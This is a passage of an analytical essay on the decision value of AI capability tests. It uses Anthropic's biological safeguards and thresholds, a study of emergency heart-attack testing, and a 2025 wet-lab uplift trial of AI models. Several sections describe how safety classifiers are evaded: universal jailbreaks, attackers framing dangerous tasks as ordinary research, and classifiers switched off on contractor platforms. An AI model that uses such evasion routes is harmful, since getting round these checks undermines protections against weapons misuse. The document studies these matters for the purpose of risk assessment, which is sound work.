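At a distance of two, the test and the clarification are each worth 0.0085, but together they are worth 0.050, almost three times their sum. With just one, the developer changes its decision only if the score or the line is more than two points from where it expected. With both, two smaller surprises are enough, such as a score 1.2 points higher than expected and a line 1.2 points lower. Once the developer has clarified the line, a perfect test adds 0.042, about five times its value alone.

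Uncertainty about the line therefore doesn't reduce a test's value in this model, but gives the developer a second thing to investigate. The two investigations make each other more useful at distances of more than about 0.7 from the line, and partly replace each other at shorter distances. When the best guesses coincide, each investigation alone is worth 0.399, but both together are worth 0.564, less than the sum of 0.798.

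An unclear line also gives a developer reason to add safeguards earlier when missing a danger is worse than protecting unnecessarily. In the earlier example, where each point of missed danger was 20 times as bad as a point of unnecessary protection, the developer should add safeguards once its best guess of the model's capability is within 1.16 standard deviations of the line. Uncertainty about the line raises the relevant standard deviation from 1 point to √2 points, so the developer should add them once that guess is within 1.64 points of its best guess of the line. This calculation justifies some precaution without a special rule for doubtful cases.

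Anthropic's doubts about attackers' skills and about tacit knowledge are mostly doubts about where the threshold is, because both affect how much help from a model would be dangerous. If its models were well below the threshold, research on those questions would make its capability tests several times more valuable. Its frontier models are probably close to the threshold or past it, so the research would add less to the tests' value.

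### Adjusting safeguards by degrees

If a developer can set its protections anywhere on a scale, a test's value doesn't peak sharply at any one threshold. It grows roughly with the square of how far the results move the developer's beliefs, as in De Lara and Gossner's insurance example.

The normal model gives a simple example. Let the right strength of protection for a model equal its true score θ, and let the developer lose the square of the gap between θ and the strength it chooses. Protections that are one point too weak or too strong cost 1 unit, and protections that are two points off cost 4. The best choice is then the developer's best guess of θ, and its expected loss equals the variance (the squared standard deviation) of its beliefs. Before the test the variance is s². After a test with an error of e, it is s²e²/(s² + e²). The reduction is

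value of the test = s⁴/(s² + e²) = r²

where r is the same quantity as in the earlier model, the standard deviation of the new best guess as seen before the test. With s = 1, a perfect test is worth 1 unit, a test with an error of 1 is worth 0.5 and a test with an error of 2 is worth 0.2.

This formula doesn't include the distance between the best guess and the line. The test with an error of 2 is worth 40% as much as the test with an error of 1 for every model, whereas with only two options that percentage depended heavily on how far the model was from the line. An evaluator advising such a developer should test where the stakes are high enough to matter and the results are likely to change its estimates most.

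The pattern does not hold at the low end of the scale. A test is worth nothing if the model is so weak that it calls for no protection and no plausible result would change that.

Anthropic can adjust several parts of its biological safeguards in this way. The main ones are classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic can widen or narrow the range of requests they block, and it exempts some users whose work requires unrestricted answers. In February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, users with American security clearances had access through a separate government product, and other exemptions covered a few hundred people. Anthropic has also adjusted the ASL-3 package itself. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop,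 because it thought the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It wanted fewer false alarms, but it still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* illustrates this overlap with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can exploit the overlap by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A single score for biological capability helps little in deciding which requests to block. Test results are much more useful if they show which tasks the model performs well and which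 of those an attacker would need.

The choice in May 2025 was still mostly a jump. Before it, Anthropic held all its models only to the ASL-2 standards, and afterwards Opus 4 had real-time classifiers and stronger security. The smooth calculation describes the adjustments since then better than it describes that choice.

### Adding safeguards whenever the result is unclear

Now suppose the developer decides that any unclear result calls for safeguards. The unclear band extends two points on either side of the best guess of the line. The developer's best guess of the model's score is in the middle of the band, with a standard deviation of 1.

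If the developer acted on its best guess of the line, a perfect test would be worth 0.40 units, the maximum. Under the precautionary rule, the developer will remove the safeguards only if the true score turns out to be below the band. The chance of that is 2.3%, and removing the safeguards would then save about 2.4 units on average. The test is therefore worth 0.054 units, about a seventh as much. If the developer already knows that the score is in the band, the test is worth nothing, because the developer will keep the safeguards whatever the exact score is.

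A developer might adopt this rule because it thinks safeguards are worthwhile for any model in the band. The developer's real line is then the band's lower edge, and the earlier formula applies with distances measured from that edge. A perfect test is worth 0.40 for a model whose expected score is at the lower edge and 0.0085 for one in the middle of the band, so expensive tests are best used on models expected to score at the lower edge.

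Anthropic reserves its more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it needs more evidence to choose between ASL-2 and ASL-3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with ASL-2 safeguards, scored 0.76 on a long virology task with an ASL-3 threshold of 0.8, so more evidence could change its safeguards. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on a second task with the same threshold, and another trial would almost certainly not change its safeguards.

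A test could also be valuable if it might justify removing safeguards, but that would take very strong evidence. With the illustrative figures above, the test would have to show that the unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by less than 1 in 160,000. The benefit of removing the safeguards also can't exceed the burden they impose, and Anthropic says it has been able to run ASL-3 at a reasonable cost.

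Anthropic's treatment of its frontier models fits the precautionary rule best. Uncertainty about the line created the unclear band, but tests in the middle of the band would still have been very useful to a developer that acted on its best guess. They stopped affecting Anthropic's decision because the company chose safeguards whenever it was in doubt. The new policy made that choice firmer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the company has committed to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

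The rule is reasonable while safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. It would be much harder to follow if the safeguards were more demanding. Anthropic says it may be unable to meet the highest levels of its old policy on its own, and cites a RAND report that describes the strongest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". A developer that had to stop work whenever it could not rule out the need for such safeguards would have a strong reason to want better tests.

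### A second threshold, with the opposite default

Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which could be worse than anything in nature. It added a version of this threshold in March 2025, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. The company has treated unclear results on this threshold as a sign that its models are still below it.

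The February results for Opus 4.6 were mixed. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic had decided would be enough to rule out the dangerous capability. But on questions about creative biological engineering, the model scored 0.603, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Six computational tasks each had a lower and an upper threshold. Opus 4.6 passed all six lower thresholds and three of the upper ones, so three results fell in between. Anthropic concluded that the model was not yet at the dangerous level and rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

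Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May 2026. The earlier wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on the company's August risk report. The new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet it, a model would have to enable a well-funded team to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have had to do. Anthropic said in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold.

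Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely, and the new wording is more specific. But it may also have moved the line upward. In the normal model, moving a known line from an AI model's expected score to two points above it reduces the value of a perfect test from 0.40 to 0.0085, although nobody has learned anything new about the AI model. A developer can therefore remove most of the reason for testing by redefining the threshold, whether or not the new definition is better.

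In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical review, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it reasonable to focus mainly on models replacing scarce experts but worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon. Mowshowitz also no longer takes such thresholds literally, expecting a leading developer to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it is technically below the line. On this view, a test affects safeguards mainly through the developer's own estimate of the risk, and the relevant line is the developer's indifference point. The written threshold matters more to outsiders, who have no other way to check whether the developer is keeping its word. Mowshowitz thinks developers should honor their thresholds even where the thresholds seem mistaken, because developers in a hurry to release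 a model will find it easy to rationalize exceptions.

Later models have come closer to the line. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for new weapons, but found the judgment less clear than before. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic held the same view "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Thorough testing matters more here than for the older threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, points out that Anthropic based its conclusion mostly on human experts finding the model's judgment and ideas inadequate. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Evidence from more experts would be valuable for a model close to the line.

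The result would still change less than it might seem. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. But its classifiers already covered a great deal of biology before any model had formally crossed. A finding that a model has crossed adds less when the developer already has broad protections in place.

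### What tests in the unclear band can still change

A test may affect which safeguards a model gets even if it can't affect whether the model gets any. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a biological weapon. It therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are methods of evading its classifiers on many different questions, and pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for finding a new one. It acknowledges that it would be less confident in its safeguards if a short conversation could help significantly. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that one could, because an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems. An uplift trial that compared a single session with months of access would provide direct evidence on this disagreement. Even if Opus 4.6 stayed at ASL-3, the result could change which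 attacks Anthropic worked hardest to stop.

A developer that has already decided to use safeguards also needs to know whether they are working. The Next Web reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

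Anthropic later searched the conversations with a Claude model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, but it now thinks similar gaps are more likely to exist. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

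No capability test would have found this gap. In the yes-or-no example, a developer with a prior of 50% expects to lose 50 units without safeguards and 2.5 with them. It therefore adds them, and a perfect capability test is worth 2.5 units. If there is a 10% chance that the safeguards aren't running at all, an audit that would find and fix the failure is worth 10% × (50 − 2.5) = 4.75 units, nearly twice as much as the test. Anthropic's gap affected only some of its users, so the gain from finding it would have been smaller. But evaluators with limited time should consider whether checking the safeguards would be more useful than measuring the capability again.

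Other decision-makers can also use a capability test, and their indifference points may be very different. Suppose a government is deciding whether to require safeguards from every developer. It considers a needless requirement and a missed danger equally bad, at 100 units each, so its indifference point is 50%. If it also thinks current models have a 50% chance of being dangerous, the test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is worth 35 units to it. The same test is worth nothing to a developer that has the same prior but would add safeguards after either result.

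This difference helps explain why Anthropic could act on its own evidence but found it a weak basis for persuading others. A 15% or 30% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was enough for a company that could add safeguards at a reasonable cost. A government with an indifference point of 50% would want much stronger evidence than the quick tests provide. A noisier test is worth less to the government too, only 10 units if its sensitivity and specificity are both 60%.

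Any such value also depends on the government's willingness to act on the result. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 discussion of the "zone of ambiguity" that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. It had expected a model crossing a threshold to be a good moment to press for wider action, but it now regards getting that action as a long-term project.

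## Heart-attack tests aimed by wrong risk estimates

Every calculation so far takes the tester's prior as given, so none shows what happens when it is wrong. Emergency medicine offers unusually good evidence on this, because hospitals have records of what later happened to patients whom doctors chose not to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used such records to study how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack (a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart). They concluded that doctors test many patients whose risk is predictably low and fail to test many whose risk is predictably high.

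### The tests and the risk model

The definitive test is cardiac catheterization, in which a cardiologist guides an instrument into the arteries and injects dye to look for a blockage on an x-ray. The cardiologist can open a blockage during the same procedure by inserting a small tube called a stent. Catheterization costs about $28,000 and causes a stroke in about 0.4% of patients. Doctors can instead start with a stress test, which costs about $4,000 and checks how the heart copes with exertion, but a patient with a positive result still needs catheterization.

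The study covers 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. It leaves out patients aged 80 or over and others too ill to gain much from invasive treatment. Doctors ordered one of the two tests at 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or heart surgery.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. The model used 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, such as age, past diagnoses, two years of laboratory results and the main symptom. They trained it on 75% of the patients and, for most of their results, compared its predictions with doctors' decisions for the other 25%.

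In the safeguard example, a test loses value above the indifference point because a developer who thinks danger is likely can add safeguards without it. Catheterization, by contrast, only becomes more valuable as the risk rises, because a cardiologist can't place a stent without it. The stress test does lose its value at high risk, because high-risk patients should go straight to catheterization. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021) found no level of risk at which stress tests, as doctors used them, were worth their cost.

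### Low-risk patients whom doctors tested

The table divides the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column gives, for each risk range, the share of all visits at which doctors ordered a test.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life saved | Visits with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
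| Middle | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

If a year of life is worth $150,000, a common figure in health economics, doctors should have skipped 62% of the tests. This isn't visible in the average cost across all tests, which was $89,714 per year of life and looks like good value.

Doctors may also treat some patients unnecessarily after a positive result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that this would make testing look more productive than it is, so the true share of wasted tests would be higher than they estimate.

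### High-risk patients whom doctors left untested

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest risk range. This shows that they disagreed with the model, but it doesn't show who was right. A doctor can consider how a patient looks and what the patient says, and the model didn't have that information. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) describes the general problem that test results exist only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, and the others may differ in ways that the data don't show. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) identifies a related failure in models that predict heart attacks from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

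Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would produce 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors actually found. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECG data for the patients who had it, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors clearly had information that the original model lacked.

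Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted how many untested patients died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage within 30 days, rather than guessing the missing test results. Clinical guidelines suggest testing a group of patients if more than 2% of them would have such an event if untested. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% among the 0.15% with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% among the next 0.75%.

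Doctors may have recognized the danger and judged these patients too frail for a stent, but such private knowledge accounts for only part of the problem. The high-risk untested patients were 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients' 57.8 and well below the 68.5 of patients with a recorded reason to avoid invasive treatment. Doctors also order an ECG for anyone they even slightly suspect of a heart problem, however frail, so they seem not to have suspected the high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG. The event rate among those patients was still 4.3%, compared with 7.5% when patients with ECGs were included.

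The strength of this evidence depends partly on the threshold. The 2% figure is the medical profession's convention. Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculate that valuing a year of life at $150,000 corresponds to a threshold event rate of a little over 3%. The two riskiest groups are far above both figures, but the unsuspected patients are only slightly above the second. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which researchers can use records of this kind to detect systematic mistakes by doctors, judges and managers.

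### Shifts that tested more

A natural experiment gives more direct evidence. Triage nurses assess patients on arrival, and what they notice and pass on can affect whether a doctor orders a test. As a result, doctors test more often on some shifts than on others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients across 3,951 shifts, adjusting for predicted risk and for the time of day, day of the week and time of year.

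On average, arriving during a high-testing shift had no significant effect on patients' health. For patients in the highest risk range, however, arriving during the highest-testing shifts rather than the lowest-testing ones reduced deaths over the next year by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, from a typical rate of 7.7%.

One objection is that high-testing shifts might have had healthier patients or better care in general. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found no significant differences in patients' age, sex, income or heart-disease risk factors, and only a tiny difference in predicted risk. They also argue that better general care would have helped low-risk patients too. This second argument is weaker, because in the same analysis patients with almost no predicted risk were slightly more likely to die after arriving on a high-testing shift, and the increase was larger than the dangers of the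 tests could plausibly explain. The result is only borderline significant, but it suggests that the shifts differed in some other way or that the statistical model fits low-risk patients poorly.

The estimated benefit also looks too large. Doctors tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts and 32.3% on the highest-testing quarter. The study's cost calculations assume that one heart attack in five is fatal and that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm. On those assumptions, if 43% of the extra tests found a blockage, the extra testing would reduce deaths by about 0.6 percentage points, less than a quarter of the estimate. The assumed treatment benefit is conservative, because it comes from trials in which the comparison patients at least had a diagnosis and drugs. Still, the experiment is better evidence that testing helps these patients than of how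 much it helps.

The number of patients doctors wrongly left untested is even less certain. An August 2021 draft by Mullainathan and Obermeyer put it at 61% of the number tested, while the 2023 revision gives a range from 15.6% to 99.5%. At the low end, an ideal policy would cut total testing by 47%, but 29% of the remaining tests would go to patients doctors now overlook. National data from Medicare, the American insurance program mainly for older people, show the same two errors. About 53% of tests weren't worth their cost, and missed tests came to at least 18% of those performed.

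### Why doctors misjudge the risk

Payment per test could explain why doctors test patients who don't need it, but not why they fail to test patients who do. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked for mistakes in how doctors estimate risk.

They built a series of models, each with more variables than the last. The one that best predicted test results used 224 variables, while the one that best matched doctors' decisions used only 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage but not whom doctors tested, which suggests that doctors ignore it. Doctors gave most of the 49 variables roughly the right weight.

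Chest pain was a clear exception. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Doctors generally gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this evidence suggestive, because doctors' use of the recorded facts may be connected with information missing from the records.

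Ordering fewer tests doesn't correct these mistakes. On the lowest-testing shifts, the testing rate was 87% lower than on the highest-testing shifts for the lowest-risk patients and 82% lower for the highest-risk patients. Experience may help more, since with each additional year after residency, doctors tested the highest-risk patients 0.58 percentage points more often and the lowest-risk patients slightly less often.

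Doctors can also have poor information and know it. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, describes a study of 4.67 million chest x-rays in which the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often also missed the most cases. Under the study's assumptions, less skilled radiologists know their readings are unreliable and diagnose more patients to compensate. The emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model believe their estimates are correct. In the terms used here, the radiologists are uncertain but well calibrated, while the emergency doctors have a miscalibrated prior.

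### What a wrong prior does to a test

The safeguard example shows how much such a mistake can matter. It uses a 90%/80% test and sets the loss at 100 for a missed danger and 5 for needless safeguards. Suppose a tester assigns the same prior to many AI models that look alike. The true rate is the share of those models that are dangerous.

First, suppose the tester believes the rate is 0.5% when it is really 5%. Because 0.5% is below the testing range (1.1% to 28.6%), the tester skips the test and leaves off the safeguards, for an average loss of 5% × 100 = 5. Acting on the test would have given an average loss of 1 + (9 × 5%) = 1.45, which is 3.55 lower.

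A rule that forced the tester to run the test wouldn't be enough, because the wrong prior affects how the tester reads the result as well as whether they choose to test. A flag raises the tester's probability from 0.5% to only 2.2%, which is still below the indifference point, so the tester would dismiss it. Someone who started from the true rate would put the probability at 19% after the same flag and add safeguards.

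Now suppose the tester believes the rate is 4% when it is really 0.5%. The tester expects the test to save 2.64 per model, so they run it and add safeguards after every flag. Of every 1,000 models, 5 are dangerous. The test catches 4.5 of them on average, saving 450, but it also flags 199 harmless models, and adding safeguards to those wastes 995. The net loss is 545, or about 0.55 per model, even if the test is free.

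| Believed rate | True rate | Value the tester expects | Actual value if the tester acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 0 | 3.55 |
| 4% | 0.5% | 2.64 | −0.55 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.20 | −3.00 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.82 | 17.20 |

In the third row, testing leads to a more dangerous mistake. A tester who believes the rate is 20% would add safeguards without a test, which is the right choice when the true rate is 50%. But the same tester would trust a clear result enough to remove them, and the test wrongly clears one dangerous model in ten.

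In the last row, the test is worth far more than the tester expects. Without it, the tester would leave the safeguards off and lose 20 on average. With it, the average loss is 2.8, the same as for a tester who had the correct prior and ran the same test. A prior can be wrong by a factor of ten and do no harm after the test, as long as it and the true probability both lie in the testing range.

This is consistent with the theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average, because the theorem calculates that average using the decision-maker's own probabilities. By those probabilities, the tester who believes the rate is 4% gains 2.64. The loss of 0.55 appears only when the same outcomes are averaged using the true rate of 0.5%. The loss comes from acting on the wrong estimate, since a tester who knew the true rate would ignore the flags and lose nothing by seeing them.

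A developer could instead commit in advance to act on every flag, whatever its prior. That would gain 3.55 per model if the true rate were 5% and lose 0.55 if it were 0.5%. If these are the only two possible rates, the commitment is worthwhile when the chance that the true rate is 5% is above about 13%.

### Too little doubt about a good guess

A tester can also have the right best guess but too much confidence in it. In the model with a capability score, suppose the best guess is two units below the line. The tester thinks the standard deviation is 0.5, but it should be 1. The value of perfect information is then

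with s = 0.5: 0.5 × L(4) = 0.0000036

with s = 1: 1 × L(2) = 0.0085

The overconfident tester understates the value by a factor of about 2,400. The factor is about 20 at one unit from the line and only 2 on the line. Overconfidence therefore does little to discourage testing of close calls, but it can make all other tests look pointless.

If a perfect test costs 0.01 units, a tester with the correct standard deviation should buy it for any AI model within about 1.9 units of the decision threshold. The overconfident tester buys it only within about 0.8 units, and so wrongly skips the models between those two distances.

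Overconfident testers also give test results too little weight. Suppose the best guess is two units below the line, and a test with an error of 1 returns a score three units above the line, or five above the guess. The tester should give the result a weight of one half and raise the estimate by 2.5 units, which puts it past the line. An overconfident tester gives the result a weight of one fifth, raises the estimate by only one unit, and still doesn't apply the safeguards.

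### Finding the mistake

The easiest check is to write down a prediction before each test and compare it with the result, as some forecasters have done for trials of AI uplift. This can expose overconfidence quickly. A tester who believes the standard deviation is 0.5 expects about one in 20 accurate results to fall more than one unit from the best guess. If the standard deviation is really 1, about six in 20 will.

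A record of past tests covers only the cases that someone chose to test. It can show that many tests were unnecessary, but it provides little evidence about the cases that the tester skipped. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's risk model learned mostly from tested patients and overestimated the risk of the others. The researchers could correct for this because untreated heart attacks soon produce symptoms or deaths that hospitals record. An AI developer can't rely on a similar record, because serious misuse may be rare, delayed or hidden.

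The remedy is to test some cases at random, regardless of the prior. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say that randomly testing some high-risk patients would have been the ideal experiment. The differences between shifts were a free substitute, but they provide no information about patients whom doctors wouldn't test on any shift. However, by the study's figures, 1,000 catheterizations would cost $28 million and cause about four strokes, so it would make sense to draw the random sample from patients whose risk is at least in dispute.

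False alarms make a random check of AI models harder. The 90%/80% test would flag 20.4% of models if 0.5% of them were dangerous and 23.5% if 5% were, and telling these rates apart reliably would take about 1,000 tests. A more accurate test needs far fewer. If a test never made mistakes, 60 randomly chosen models would be enough, because the chance of finding two or more dangerous ones is about 4% if the true rate is 0.5% and 81% if it is 5%.

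Suppose each of these accurate tests costs 1 unit. A tester who is certain that the rate is 0.5% expects each test to save only 0.5 units, so the whole check appears to waste 30 units. If the tester allows a 10% chance that the rate is 5%, the expected saving rises to 0.95 units per test and the expected waste falls to 3 units. The tester can also learn from the check that similar models need testing, which is worth about 0.27 units for each later model, so the check would make up its expected loss after about 11 more models. Even slight doubt about the prior can justify some tests that the prior alone would rule out.

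No developer has 60 comparable frontier models to choose from. Developers would have to pool results across companies or include older models and several domains, which would make the findings less informative about any one kind of danger.

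## How far the 2025 wet-lab trial moved risk estimates

In emergency medicine, a wrong estimate of risk can send tests to the wrong patients. The field offers less evidence on how far test results change those estimates, because doctors rarely write them down beforehand. Researchers did record such estimates for one test of AI models. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to forecast the result and to estimate the risk of a large outbreak. It asked 65 of them to estimate the risk again after they learned the result.

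### The trial and its result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

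The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks. These represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used harmless materials. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table combines these figures with single-task success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and intervals from the trial paper.

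| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

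Every interval includes 1, so no single comparison establishes that the models helped. Other results suggest a small benefit. People with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average, and their success rate was significantly higher among participants who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

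The trial is much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If a quarter of all novices could complete the core tasks with a model's help, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would be about five in a million. If a tenth could, the chance would be about one in ten.

The result also applies to a particular kind of user. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because more skilled users or better tools might get more out of the same models.

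### How wrong forecasts weakened the test

Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and few people succeeded. The researchers later calculated that this left the trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

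These percentages are the trial's chances of detecting effects of those sizes. Suppose someone thought models were equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 5%, a trial that found no significant difference should lower their probability of doubling from 50% to 40%. If the choice were between tripling and no effect, the probability of tripling should fall from 50% to 22%. The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence against such effects, because the model group did slightly worse than the control group.

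A wrong prior can therefore weaken the test meant to correct it, as well as misdirect the choice of what to test. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group, while detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take only about 50. A repeat of the same size could detect a very large effect but would often miss a doubling.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters made the same kind of mistake as the trial's designers. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would succeed. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists,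 who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. With so few forecasters of each type, these differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

### Risk estimates before and after

The surveyed forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Among the 15 people with the most accurate forecasts of the trial, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

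The fall is small next to the forecasters' disagreement. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The size of the fall also depends on who is counted. In a footnote, Parry and colleagues give the first survey's median as 0.3% for the 65 people who answered twice and 0.2% for all 77, but their main text gives 0.3% for all 77.

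The trial may not explain the whole change in the survey's estimates, because the forecasters saw one another's estimates as well as the trial's result before answering again. Their second-round estimates were much closer together, as one would expect if they also adjusted toward the group. A comparison group that saw the other forecasts but not the trial's result would have separated the two influences.

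A novice's laboratory skill is only one of the things an outbreak depends on, which may explain why forecasters who had expected five times as many successes in the model group lowered their risk estimates by only a third. If AI-assisted novices accounted for a third of the 0.3% risk, even a trial that ruled them out completely could lower the estimate only to 0.2%. The forecasters revised their views of novices' laboratory skill much more than their views of outbreak risk.

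An alarming result could have moved the risk estimates more. Survey respondents considered a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% of the model group succeeded.

### Which decisions the trial could have changed

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a package of protections on AI models for a year. The indifference point is the level of outbreak risk at which the package is just worth its cost. The trial could change this decision only if some possible result would move the government's estimate across that point.

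To put a value on this, we assume that an outbreak would do $1 trillion of harm and that the package would prevent one outbreak in five, whatever the risk. We also assume that the government cares only about expected costs and can adopt or drop the package freely. Its risk estimate starts at 0.3%, and the trial can have only three results, which move the estimate to 0.2% (the real result), 0.7% (if 25% of the model group succeed) or 1.3% (if 50% succeed). The 0.7% and 1.3% figures come from the survey's questions about a repeat of the trial.

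The probabilities of these results are not a free choice, because an estimate before a test has to equal the average of the possible estimates after it. Chances of 86%, 9% and 5% satisfy this:

(86% × 0.2%) + (9% × 0.7%) + (5% × 1.3%) = 0.3%

Given these three estimates, the two higher results have a combined chance of at most 20%. The government is therefore more skeptical of AI's help than most of the forecasters were. Someone who expected 27% of the model group to succeed would have no reason to more than double their risk estimate after seeing 25% succeed. The survey's medians come from different people answering different questions, and they would be inconsistent as one person's beliefs.

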